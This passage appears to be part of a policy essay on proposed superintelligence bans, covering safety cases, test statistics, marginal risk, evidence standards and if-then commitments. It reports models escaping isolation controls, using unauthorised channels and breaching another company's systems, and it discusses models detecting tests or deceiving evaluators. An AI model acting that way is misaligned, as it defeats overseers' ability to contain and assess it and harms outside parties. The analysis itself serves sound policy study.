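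The argument in this example is that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. Developers have relied heavily on such arguments, which get weaker as models improve. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reports that OpenAI could no longer rule out that one of its models had cyber capabilities rated "critical", the most dangerous rating in its own framework. For a system better than its guards at nearly everything, the argument would probably fail. The developer would then have to show that the system would not try to cause harm, which is much harder because even developers understand little of how their models work inside.

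Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that a plane with decades of service was safe anyway.

Approval systems differ in what they require and when. Details vary between countries, but the usual pattern is as follows:

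| Product | What needs approval | What the applicant must show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Human trials, then sale | Benefits outweigh risks for a stated use | Laboratory and animal studies, then trials on people |
| Airliner | Carrying passengers | Catastrophic failures are extremely improbable | Design analysis, tests of parts, test flights |
| Nuclear plant | Construction, then operation | Severe accidents are sufficiently unlikely | Reactor physics, failure records of components, tests before start-up |
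| Superintelligence, under the Statement | Development | It will be done safely and controllably | Not specified |

Advocates of a ban often say AI companies should face the same rules as everyone else, but a drug company may make a new drug and test it on volunteers before anyone knows whether it is safe. Nuclear regulation is closer to the proposed ban, because regulators judge a plant before anyone builds it. They can do so because physicists understand chain reactions well and engineers have run many earlier reactors, whereas there is no comparable theory for AI.

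### What clean tests can prove

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record by setting this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

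After *n* clean trials, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total.

Automated testers could run 30,000 trials quickly, but even if the system passed them all, this would show only that its failure rate was probably below 1 in 10,000. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is far too high if each failure could be a catastrophe, because a system that carried out a million tasks a year would fail about 100 times. To keep the yearly chance of even one failure to 1 per cent, its failure rate would have to be 1 in 100 million, and showing that would take about 300 million clean trials.

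Other industries run into the same limit. Before approving a drug for long-term use, regulators generally expect companies to have given it to about 1,500 people. If none of them suffers a particular side effect, the calculation rules out only rates above about 1 in 500. Regulators accept this because they can watch for rarer effects after approval and withdraw the drug. Airliners must meet a much stricter standard of at most about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for each type of failure. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft, so engineers mostly rely on analysis. They duplicate critical parts, measure how often each fails and calculate how often all of them would fail together.

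The calculation also assumes that each trial is an independent sample of the conditions the system will face in use. If testers write 100 scenarios and reword each one 300 times, they have 30,000 trials but may have learned little more than they would have from 100. Even if the system never failed, the results would then support an upper bound on the failure rate closer to 3 per cent than to 1 in 10,000. Some models can also tell when they are being tested. If a system behaved badly only when it expected to succeed, trials in which it did not expect to succeed would not reveal the problem, however many were run.

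Even perfect tests cover only the system tested. Suppose a model passes 30,000 trials and its developer then trains a more capable successor. The successor has undergone no trials, so the calculation places no useful limit on its failure rate. The old results help only if there is reason to think the two systems will behave alike, and the successor's greater capability is a reason to doubt that. It may find strategies that the older model could not, including ways to deceive its testers. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at levels of capability where humanity could not recover from a failure.

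Safety approval can fail even in a mature industry such as aviation. American regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX as a variation on an aircraft in service since the 1960s. But the new version had flight-control software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people. Investigators could at least study the wreckage, and airlines could ground the remaining planes.

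For superintelligence, then, clean tests would have to come with a theory of why results from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Developers might also increase capability in small steps and check the theory's predictions at each step, but a strict halt would prevent this. MIRI's draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations and anticipates a monitored project after the halt, so it does not permanently rule out learning this way. The Statement does not address how research on existing models would lead scientists to a consensus about a model that nobody is allowed to build.

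### Whether anyone can prove a negative

A ban can set a standard of proof short of absolute safety, which answers critics who object that nobody can prove a system will never cause harm. Aviation regulators, for example, ask only for evidence that catastrophic failures are rarer than a stated rate, and companies regularly provide it. Aguirre's demand for a "guarantee" is open to the critics' objection, but he could replace the word with a maximum failure rate without weakening his case much.

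A stronger version of the objection is that nobody can currently meet even a reasonable standard. Bengio and colleagues found that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances about AI systems. A ban that depends on such assurances therefore has no foreseeable end. MIRI's researchers accept this, and reply that if nobody can show that superintelligence is safe, nobody should be building it. That reply is reasonable if the danger is as great as they think and a halt would sacrifice relatively little, but people who doubt the danger will see the ban as indefinite and unjustified.

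The benefits lost also depend on how much the ban covers. MIRI's plan would let people keep using existing models, and the coalition could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. But its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024 that was far from superintelligent. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit to leave a margin for better algorithms, and they admit that their numbers are guesses. Someone could consistently sign the Statement and reject their treaty, because the treaty would stop much AI development that the Statement does not mention.

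### Whether a law can define what it bans

Advocates have not settled on one definition of superintelligence. The Statement describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. MIRI's draft refers to AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The bill by Sanders and Casar could cover a system that merely matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Inspectors could hardly apply some of these definitions in time, because the only conclusive test of whether a system can destroy humanity would be too dangerous to run.

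The American bill tries to solve this by also banning "precursor" characteristics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that one of these is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and that the sponsors themselves have said today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. By their own description, the bill might outlaw systems already in use, although Roll Call reports Casar as saying that it would not pause all AI. Reason is a libertarian magazine and would probably dislike a clearer ban too, but the criticism is sound, because people who face up to 20 years in prison should be able to tell what is illegal.

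MIRI's draft largely avoids the difficulty by regulating things that inspectors can measure. Under the treaty, a developer that exceeds the limits on computation without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Police enforcing a speed limit likewise do not have to prove that a particular driver was dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in arms control in 1974, when they agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, but they use computation because nobody can predict capabilities before training.

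A numerical limit is clear, but it bans some harmless models and may miss a dangerous one that uses a more efficient method. It also needs regular revision. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier proposal that Miotti co-wrote, provided for lowering its thresholds as algorithms improved. A workable ban is therefore possible, but it has to cover much more than superintelligence.

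### Whether scientists could reach a consensus

A few dissenting scientists could not keep the ban in place, because "broad scientific consensus" does not require unanimity. The Statement does not specify which scientists count, how many must agree or who would ask them. The consensus must also be that development *will* be done safely, not just that it can be. Experts would therefore have to judge whether companies and governments would use a safe method when a faster one was available, and computer scientists have no special expertise in that.

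Researchers are far from agreeing even on the technical question. Many of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey took the risk of extinction seriously. Other researchers, such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who rejects a treaty, think such fears are misplaced. If the worried researchers changed their minds because the danger began to seem remote, the field might reach a consensus before anyone had shown how to control a superintelligence. A survey of general opinion would therefore be a poor test of whether safety has been shown.

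It would be better to ask an independent panel whether a particular safety case meets a standard that governments set in advance. The panel would need access to the developer's evidence, time to repeat the important experiments, and members who do not depend on AI companies for their income. MIRI's condition of a years-long record of solving alignment problems would help, because the panel could check whether past predictions had come true. A developer could in principle meet such a standard, though nobody knows how long the necessary science will take. Governments would have to agree on the panel, the standard and the required majority before the ban began, because afterwards a company close to building superintelligence could gain or lose a fortune depending on each of those choices.

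## The case for waiting until the risk is measured

Nobody has measured how dangerous superintelligence would be. People who want states to wait think this matters more than the fact that nobody can yet show it would be safe. They think anyone who wants to restrict a technology should first show what harm it adds and why the restriction would help. International law already works this way by default. Advocates of waiting defend that default but disagree among themselves about what evidence would justify departing from it.

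### A high standard for committal policy

The mildest version of this case is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), which 17 researchers wrote during a dispute over SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed days later. The researchers argue that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy", because a major law could otherwise do more harm than good. For example, the EU's AI Act and an American executive order both used the amount of computation in training to decide which models to cover, and the researchers saw no solid evidence for the thresholds. The same complaint could be made about MIRI's draft treaty.

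This version leaves room for milder measures now. Bommasani and colleagues suggest transparency requirements, reports of harm after release, and tests that would give early warning of dangerous abilities, because they expect much riskier models in the near future. By 2025 Bommasani and many of the same researchers also wanted governments to protect outsiders who test models in good faith, who can face bans or lawsuits under companies' terms of service. But the 2024 paper does not define "highly committal" or "high". A moratorium is presumably highly committal and an incident-reporting treaty is not, but two governments could accept the argument and still disagree about whether licensing is.

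Governments can wait for evidence without waiting for people to be harmed. Fei-Fei Li, one of the 17, later helped lead *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which counts modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm.

Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he argues that governments should keep their existing rules for computer systems until they understand AI's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond what existing tools make possible. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which argues that such demands can bias policy towards inaction, quotes Casado and Bommasani's group side by side, but they use "marginal risk" differently. Bommasani and colleagues treat it as a quantity that may be large or small,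 while Casado reserves the term for a new class of risk that requires "a paradigmatic shift in policy", and gives the internet worm as his example. By his definition, a model that doubled ordinary fraud might add no marginal risk.

Casado points to two false alarms. Many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, but companies have since released far more powerful models with, he writes, "minimal effects on the threat landscape". Others feared that faked videos would skew the 2024 American election, but he has seen no meaningful example. These cases are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of harm. They are much weaker evidence about today's models, because GPT-2 could not have carried out a cyberattack.

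### Measuring what AI adds

Suppose researchers want to know how much a new model helps people break into computer networks. They randomly divide novices into four groups and have each group attack 100 test networks. The results below are invented.

| What the group can use | Networks breached |
|---|---|
| Their own knowledge | 2 |
| A search engine and free hacking tools | 20 |
| The same tools and an older AI model that anyone can download | 35 |
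| The same tools and the new AI model | 40 |

People with the new model breach 38 more networks than unaided novices, 20 more than people with ordinary tools, and only 5 more than people with the older model. A regulator deciding whether to keep the new model off the market should use the figure of 5, because attackers can use the older model anyway. A government asking whether AI as a whole has made attacks easier should use the figure of 20. The figure of 38 is misleading for either purpose, because 18 of those breaches come from search engines and hacking tools, not from AI.

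The risk that AI adds to cyberattacks should be measured against a baseline that is already high. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, discuss this baseline in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). For years, anyone has been able to download fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks, and these find flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders adopted the same tools and often used them better, because they had deeper access to their own systems. A study that left fuzzers out of the baseline would credit AI with what fuzzers already do. *On the Marginal Risk of Open Foundation Models*, a paper led by Bommasani and Kapoor, found that different assumptions about risk explained some of the disagreements between past studies of models that anyone can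 download.

A poor choice of baseline can also hide a danger. If each of ten successive models adds 5 breaches, each looks nearly harmless next to its predecessor, but together they add 50. Researchers should therefore compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, as well as with the latest competing model.

The risk depends on how many attacks a gang can make as well as how often they succeed. With ordinary tools, a gang with 200 hours might spend 10 hours on each attack and succeed one time in five, so it would make 20 attempts and breach 4 networks. If AI cut the time to one hour and raised the success rate to one in four, the gang would make 200 attempts and breach 50. The success rate would rise by only a quarter, but the number of victims would rise more than twelvefold. A good study would also have to count the attacks that fail because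 defenders used the same model to fix their software first. For a large software company, that protection might outweigh the help AI gives attackers, but a small hospital may have nobody to apply the fixes.

Governments can learn a good deal about AI-assisted crime by comparing AI with existing tools, but rather little about loss of control, which is the danger behind most proposals for a treaty. Search engines do not resist being switched off, so the baseline risk is close to zero and the marginal risk is almost the whole risk. The nearest existing danger is probably a computer worm, which spreads without further instructions from its author. But a typical worm repeats the same methods, so one software fix can stop every copy, whereas an AI agent may look for another way in.

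### Probabilities without a track record

Advocates of early action on loss of control often rely on experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not base policy on these estimates, because forecasters cannot justify them to a sceptic.

An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's accident risk with records of similar drivers, but there are no such records for human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact without having seen one because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how frequency falls as size increases. They can also use physics to work out how big an asteroid would have to be to wreck global agriculture. No comparable theory links small AI failures to large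 ones. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, which might deserve trust if they had a good record.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good record would not help much. A forecaster could exaggerate rare dangers ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record. In the experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Her rival does too, but never gives a figure below 1 per cent, even when the truth is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two differ on only one event in 100. On those events her advantage is only about 0.01 points under a common scoring rule, so her average advantage is about 0.0001 points per forecast. Luck also affects their average scores, by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√*n* after *n* forecasts, so it would take around 100 million forecasts for the effect of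 luck to shrink to the size of her advantage.

This is a strong argument against treating any single estimate as a measurement, but it does not show that the risk is low. If nobody can tell whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent or one in a million, nobody can assure the public that it is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor get from uncertainty to restraint by placing the burden of proof on advocates, who must defend the high estimates they use to justify limits on freedom. Their argument rests on the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

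That principle counts heavily against monitoring thousands of AI researchers, for example. But it also applies to a company that trains a potentially dangerous model. The company is acting on the controversial belief that it can keep the model under control, and the people who would suffer if it were wrong have not agreed to take the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader commented under the essay that if such forecasts are unreliable, this one must be too. Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. This is a sensible way to choose the first few measures. As the only test, though, it would rule out any measure whose sole benefit is to prevent a catastrophe, even one that takes little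 effort, such as a plan for shutting down a runaway system.

### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Because they could be wrong, they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. They recommend *resilience* against catastrophic risks, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

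Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay explains why they prefer resilience to what they call extraordinary intervention. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies that build a tool instead of criminals who misuse it, or comes from the executive branch without the normal democratic process. They do not rule such measures out, but they want a stronger justification for each of these features. By this test, a treaty that a legislature had debated and ratified would be less extraordinary than an emergency decree with the same content.

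Advocates of waiting also doubt that restrictions would work for long. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best. To keep a dangerous ability from spreading, a government would have to control those models too, then publication, and perhaps the movement of researchers. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict encryption software because it could help criminals. Courts and officials eventually undid most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

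Resilience includes paying security experts to find flaws in the software that schools and power grids use, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These steps help whether or not an attacker uses AI. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the steps do not happen automatically and that the American government has been bad at taking them. They also concede that early internet attacks upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, that AI may do so again, and that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

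Restriction and resilience can work together, because a few months' delay could help a lot if defenders use it to fix their systems. Resilience works better against harms that people can recover from, such as a cyberattack on a hospital that can restore its records, than against a permanent loss of control over AI. Anyone who rejects all restrictions has to believe that such a loss is very unlikely or would happen slowly enough for people to stop it.

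### A presumption in favour of new technology

Some advocates of waiting start from a general rule about innovation. In 2019, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, set out an *innovation principle* in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. It argues that because most innovations benefit society and pose only modest risks, governments should clear the way for them and add guardrails where necessary. ITIF contrasts this with requiring innovators to prove their products harmless, though only the stronger forms of the precautionary principle require that.

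The philosopher Max More had proposed a similar rule, the *proactionary principle*, in 2004. It places a high value on the freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a restriction. Under the principle, officials should judge risks by the available science, not by popular fears, and should count the benefits lost to a restriction as well as its direct costs. Any restriction should be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm.

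More's last requirement is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. If nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, nobody can show that a restriction is proportionate to the risk, so every restriction fails under More's rule, however bad the possible harm.

ITIF's generalisation about past technologies is a fair starting point for judging a new technology that nobody knows anything about, but it should carry less weight once there are specific reasons for concern. Similarly, someone who knows that most mushrooms are harmless should still avoid one that has made laboratory mice ill.

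*Rules for Robots*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the standard tests of American regulation to AI, including to proposals from international bodies. Under these tests, regulators must first show that a problem exists, and it should normally be systemic rather than a few isolated examples. The paper allows that existential risks may need more aggressive solutions, but only once someone has shown that the danger is large enough, and it does not explain how anyone could do so.

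Yann LeCun has compared a treaty on superintelligence to banning jet engines in 1920. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, so negotiators in 1920 would have known almost nothing about what they were banning, and later generations might have gone without cheap air travel. This is a good argument against writing detailed rules for machines nobody has designed. But in 1919 more than two dozen states had already signed a convention requiring certificates of airworthiness for aircraft flying between countries, and it did not prevent the invention of the jet. Aircraft also crash one at a time, so engineers can learn from each crash, and LeCun's analogy works only if people will be able to learn from AI failures in the same way.

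### The United States at the UN and at home

The United States, the most powerful opponent of international restrictions, says little about standards of proof. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The United States had already declined to sign a declaration at a summit in Paris that year, but *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the think tank CSIS, calls the UN statement a sharper break because American officials had not explicitly rejected global governance in Paris. Axios (2025) warned that the United States might stay out of any future agreement on handling AI disasters.

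Kratsios repeated the message in New Delhi in February 2026. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". On 25 June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity", not primarily through restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

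By then his own government had imposed one of the most drastic restrictions on AI so far. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, a leading American developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers did not get them back until 1 July, after Helberg spoke. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order in June had called only for a "voluntary framework" giving officials early access to new models, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

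The withdrawal had all three features of an extraordinary intervention. Neither model had caused a known catastrophe, the burden fell on the developer, and the executive branch acted alone. A month earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that governments would be forced into extraordinary actions if they failed to invest in resilience. To be consistent, anyone who opposes a treaty because the risk is unmeasured should have similar doubts about the Commerce Department's action. Other governments can reasonably cite the withdrawal as a precedent for acting before harm occurs, but it lasted 19 days and was easy to reverse, so it supports only similar measures.

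American leaders still opposed international control of AI at the UN in September, after the July breach of Hugging Face. Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and said the United States would watch the technology through its Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). At the Security Council the next day, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned that people could lose control of AI and asked for international safeguards. Kratsios said such worries were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create a new global governance structure, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

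Sceptics have some reason to discount the companies' warnings. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace. They might not believe their own warnings, or they might believe them but be unwilling to slow down while their rivals continue. The second explanation would be an argument for common rules.

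American policy is less hostile to cooperation than these speeches suggest. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, but also quotes Kratsios warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Kratsios objects mainly to who would hold the power, and Trump also objects to losing growth and the lead over China. Better measurements of risk might persuade them to restrict more models at home, but would not by themselves persuade them to let an international body do it.

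### What would be enough to end the wait

Researchers can often gather evidence about AI-assisted crime before a company releases a model, by running a study like the one with the test networks. Bommasani and colleagues want this kind of testing. It is reasonable to demand measurement first in this case, provided that developers give researchers access and governments act on the results.

Casado's condition is a new class of risk, and the July breach may meet it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into another company's systems. Ordinary software does not do this unless somebody programs it to. But the models were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards, so a sceptic could call the breach a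 containment failure that better security would prevent. Casado's essay, written 19 months before the breach, does not settle which description he should accept. Advocates of waiting who do not say in advance what would count as a new class of risk can explain away each incident.

Narayanan and Kapoor's standard for extinction forecasts is harder to meet. Investigators might adapt the asteroid method by recording many small losses of control and estimating how much rarer such events become as they become more serious. They would also need a reason to think that large failures follow the same pattern as small ones, and a system clever enough to hide its intentions could break the pattern. Without that reason, nobody could meet the standard before a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that concrete evidence may come too late, so they favour measures that would be useful anyway.

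*AI as Normal Technology* offers a more practical test, because it makes predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like earlier technologies. Some of these predictions could prove wrong well before any disaster. Governments would still have to decide which failed predictions should lead to which restrictions.

The events of 2026 have changed what the American government does more than what it argues. It still rejects global governance, but it has restricted models at home and made a deal with China. In May, before the breach, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that limits on access might help for a while, but they were writing about criminals' use of AI. Their concession brings them closer to supporting a short delay before a powerful model's release, but no closer to supporting a treaty against superintelligence.

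## The case for measures that gather evidence and tighten at agreed thresholds

Waiting for better evidence is reasonable only if someone is collecting and sharing it, which AI companies have little commercial reason to do. Some researchers therefore treat weak evidence as a reason to regulate now, as long as the first rules mainly produce information. Others would add stricter measures that governments agree on in advance and apply only if models reach a stated level of ability.

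### Biases in the evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by the computer scientists Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that governments will systematically miss some dangers if they rely on the research that happens to exist. It describes six sources of bias, starting with companies' freedom to choose what they disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company worked to fix the problem but never published a report on its cause. Industry also pays for much of the research. The paper cites a study in which a large majority of computer science academics had taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. The field's values may be another source of bias, since a review of 100 influential machine-learning papers found that they stressed performance far more than user rights or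 ethics.

Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but subtler prejudices remain in its choice of words. Most AI researchers come from a few countries and may overlook problems elsewhere, such as caste discrimination in India. Finally, an unprecedented disaster leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes made engineers more willing to ignore warnings.

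Selective disclosure and the lack of precedent matter most for loss of control, while the neglect of caste hardly matters. Some biases can also lead people to overestimate danger. Donors who already worry about catastrophe pay for some of the research on it, and a team that catches a model deceiving its overseers can publish its result more easily than a team that finds nothing. These biases are therefore a better reason to seek evidence from people without a stake in the answer than to raise or lower any estimate of the risk.

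### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change, called the science too uncertain to justify drastic measures. Casper and colleagues print these statements beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress objected to California's bill on frontier models, and invite readers to guess who said what. Bommasani's group of 17 researchers called for a high standard of proof, and Casper and colleagues report that five of them had industry ties that their article did not disclose. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later said that a demand for scientific proof was "always a formula for inaction and delay".

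The resemblance is a reason to check who wants the delay, but it does not show that they are wrong. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing evidence of deaths that had happened. Nobody has comparable evidence about loss of control. Tobacco executives also denied that their product was dangerous, whereas the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have warned the UN Security Council about theirs. Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the doubters were wrong, but a fair test of the doubters' record would also include alarms that proved false.

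The comparison with tobacco is more useful as an argument for disclosure. Tobacco companies knew more about the dangers of smoking than they told the public, and a rule requiring them to publish their research would have helped even people who were still undecided about those dangers.

### Rules that produce information

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it strengthens the case for process rules, because a duty to look for dangers and record them is most useful when nobody knows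 how large the dangers are.

Their distinction helps answer the complaint that governments have no solid evidence for the computing thresholds in their laws. A badly chosen threshold might keep useful products off the market if it determined which models a company could sell, but it would create only some unnecessary paperwork if it just determined which models a company had to register with a regulator.

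Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for process regulation. Developers would register frontier models, including any they used only internally, and report serious incidents. They would assess each model's risks and also commission an independent assessment. They would have to document any procedures for shutting a model down. Employees who exposed violations would have legal protection.

A less familiar proposal is to let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, because an opponent could use the record in court. If the law required safety documents, a company could no longer protect itself by staying ignorant, and one that had done less than its competitors would have to explain why.

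By February 2025 the EU had adopted 14 of the 15 objectives at least in part, while Britain and Canada had each adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety. More laws have followed, but coverage is still limited. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

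Casper and colleagues answer the objection that the rules would burden developers by arguing that documentation is much less burdensome than a ban and that leading companies have already promised to take many of the same steps. But a rule that only requires what these companies already do will produce little new evidence about them. Its main benefits would be independent checks and coverage of less careful developers.

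The other objection is that rules for gathering information will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. But officials can also extend rules out of habit or self-interest, which is one reason to agree in advance on the conditions for stricter measures.

### How an if-then commitment works

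An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take stated precautions if an AI model gains a stated ability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example concerns a model that could advise someone on making a chemical or biological weapon. It has four parts:

1. A capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. With the model's advice, a malicious person with a college education but no relevant expertise would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky suggests more than 10 per cent as a possible figure, and imagines someone with perhaps $50,000 and six months.
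2. A test. Nobody can ethically run the real experiment, so researchers start with something easier, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on those is probably far from the threshold. If it does well, they can ask novices to attempt harmless laboratory tasks that are about as hard as the real ones.
3. A required response. The developer may release the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do this must not release or even keep the model, which probably means pausing development as the threshold approaches.
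4. Someone who decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the response is good enough. In a voluntary policy, that is the company. Karnofsky expects the system to need outside auditors and regulation in the long run.

Suppose 100 novices attempt the harmless tasks with the model's help, and seven succeed. The best estimate of the success rate is 7 per cent, which is under the 10 per cent threshold, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 14 per cent. If the safeguards apply only after someone has shown that the rate exceeds 10 per cent, the developer can carry on as before, but if they apply until the developer has shown that the rate is lower, it must add them. An agreement therefore needs to specify who bears the burden of proof as well as the numerical threshold. Leaving this out would invite a dispute just when a decision on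 safeguards is needed.

With the same success rate, a larger trial of about 400 novices would be enough to put the plausible range just below 10 per cent, but it would cost more and might take months. A cheaper remedy is to build a buffer into the agreement. It could require safeguards as soon as five novices in 100 succeeded, before anyone could show that the model had crossed the real threshold.

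Such commitments are attractive because people can accept them without agreeing on how likely the danger is. Someone who expects the ability to arrive next year will expect the safeguards then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect only to pay for some tests. Transformer points out that Bommasani's group asked for a very similar blueprint, which would match possible conditions to policy responses. A sceptic who wants proof before a strict law takes effect could therefore still help to write the law now.

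Karnofsky acknowledges that the method suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. It also works only for abilities that somebody has foreseen. Loss of control is a particularly hard case, because no single task corresponds to it and a model might conceal what it can do. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Honest evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model meets it.

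### What governments and companies have accepted

Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made such promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Governments have since signed two broader texts.

| Text | Who accepted it | What would happen at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies | A company would stop developing or releasing a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below its own threshold |
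| Call for Control, September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | A new international institution, if states created one, would convene them |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | Nothing, because it sets no thresholds |

The strictest trigger is also the oldest, and only companies accepted it. Before a summit in France in February 2025, each company was to publish its own thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from its home government where appropriate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that 12 companies had published some kind of safety framework by early 2026.

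*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) was published on 21 September with 22 leaders' signatures. It asks companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and it asks governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The call does not specify those thresholds or require states to act once convened. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

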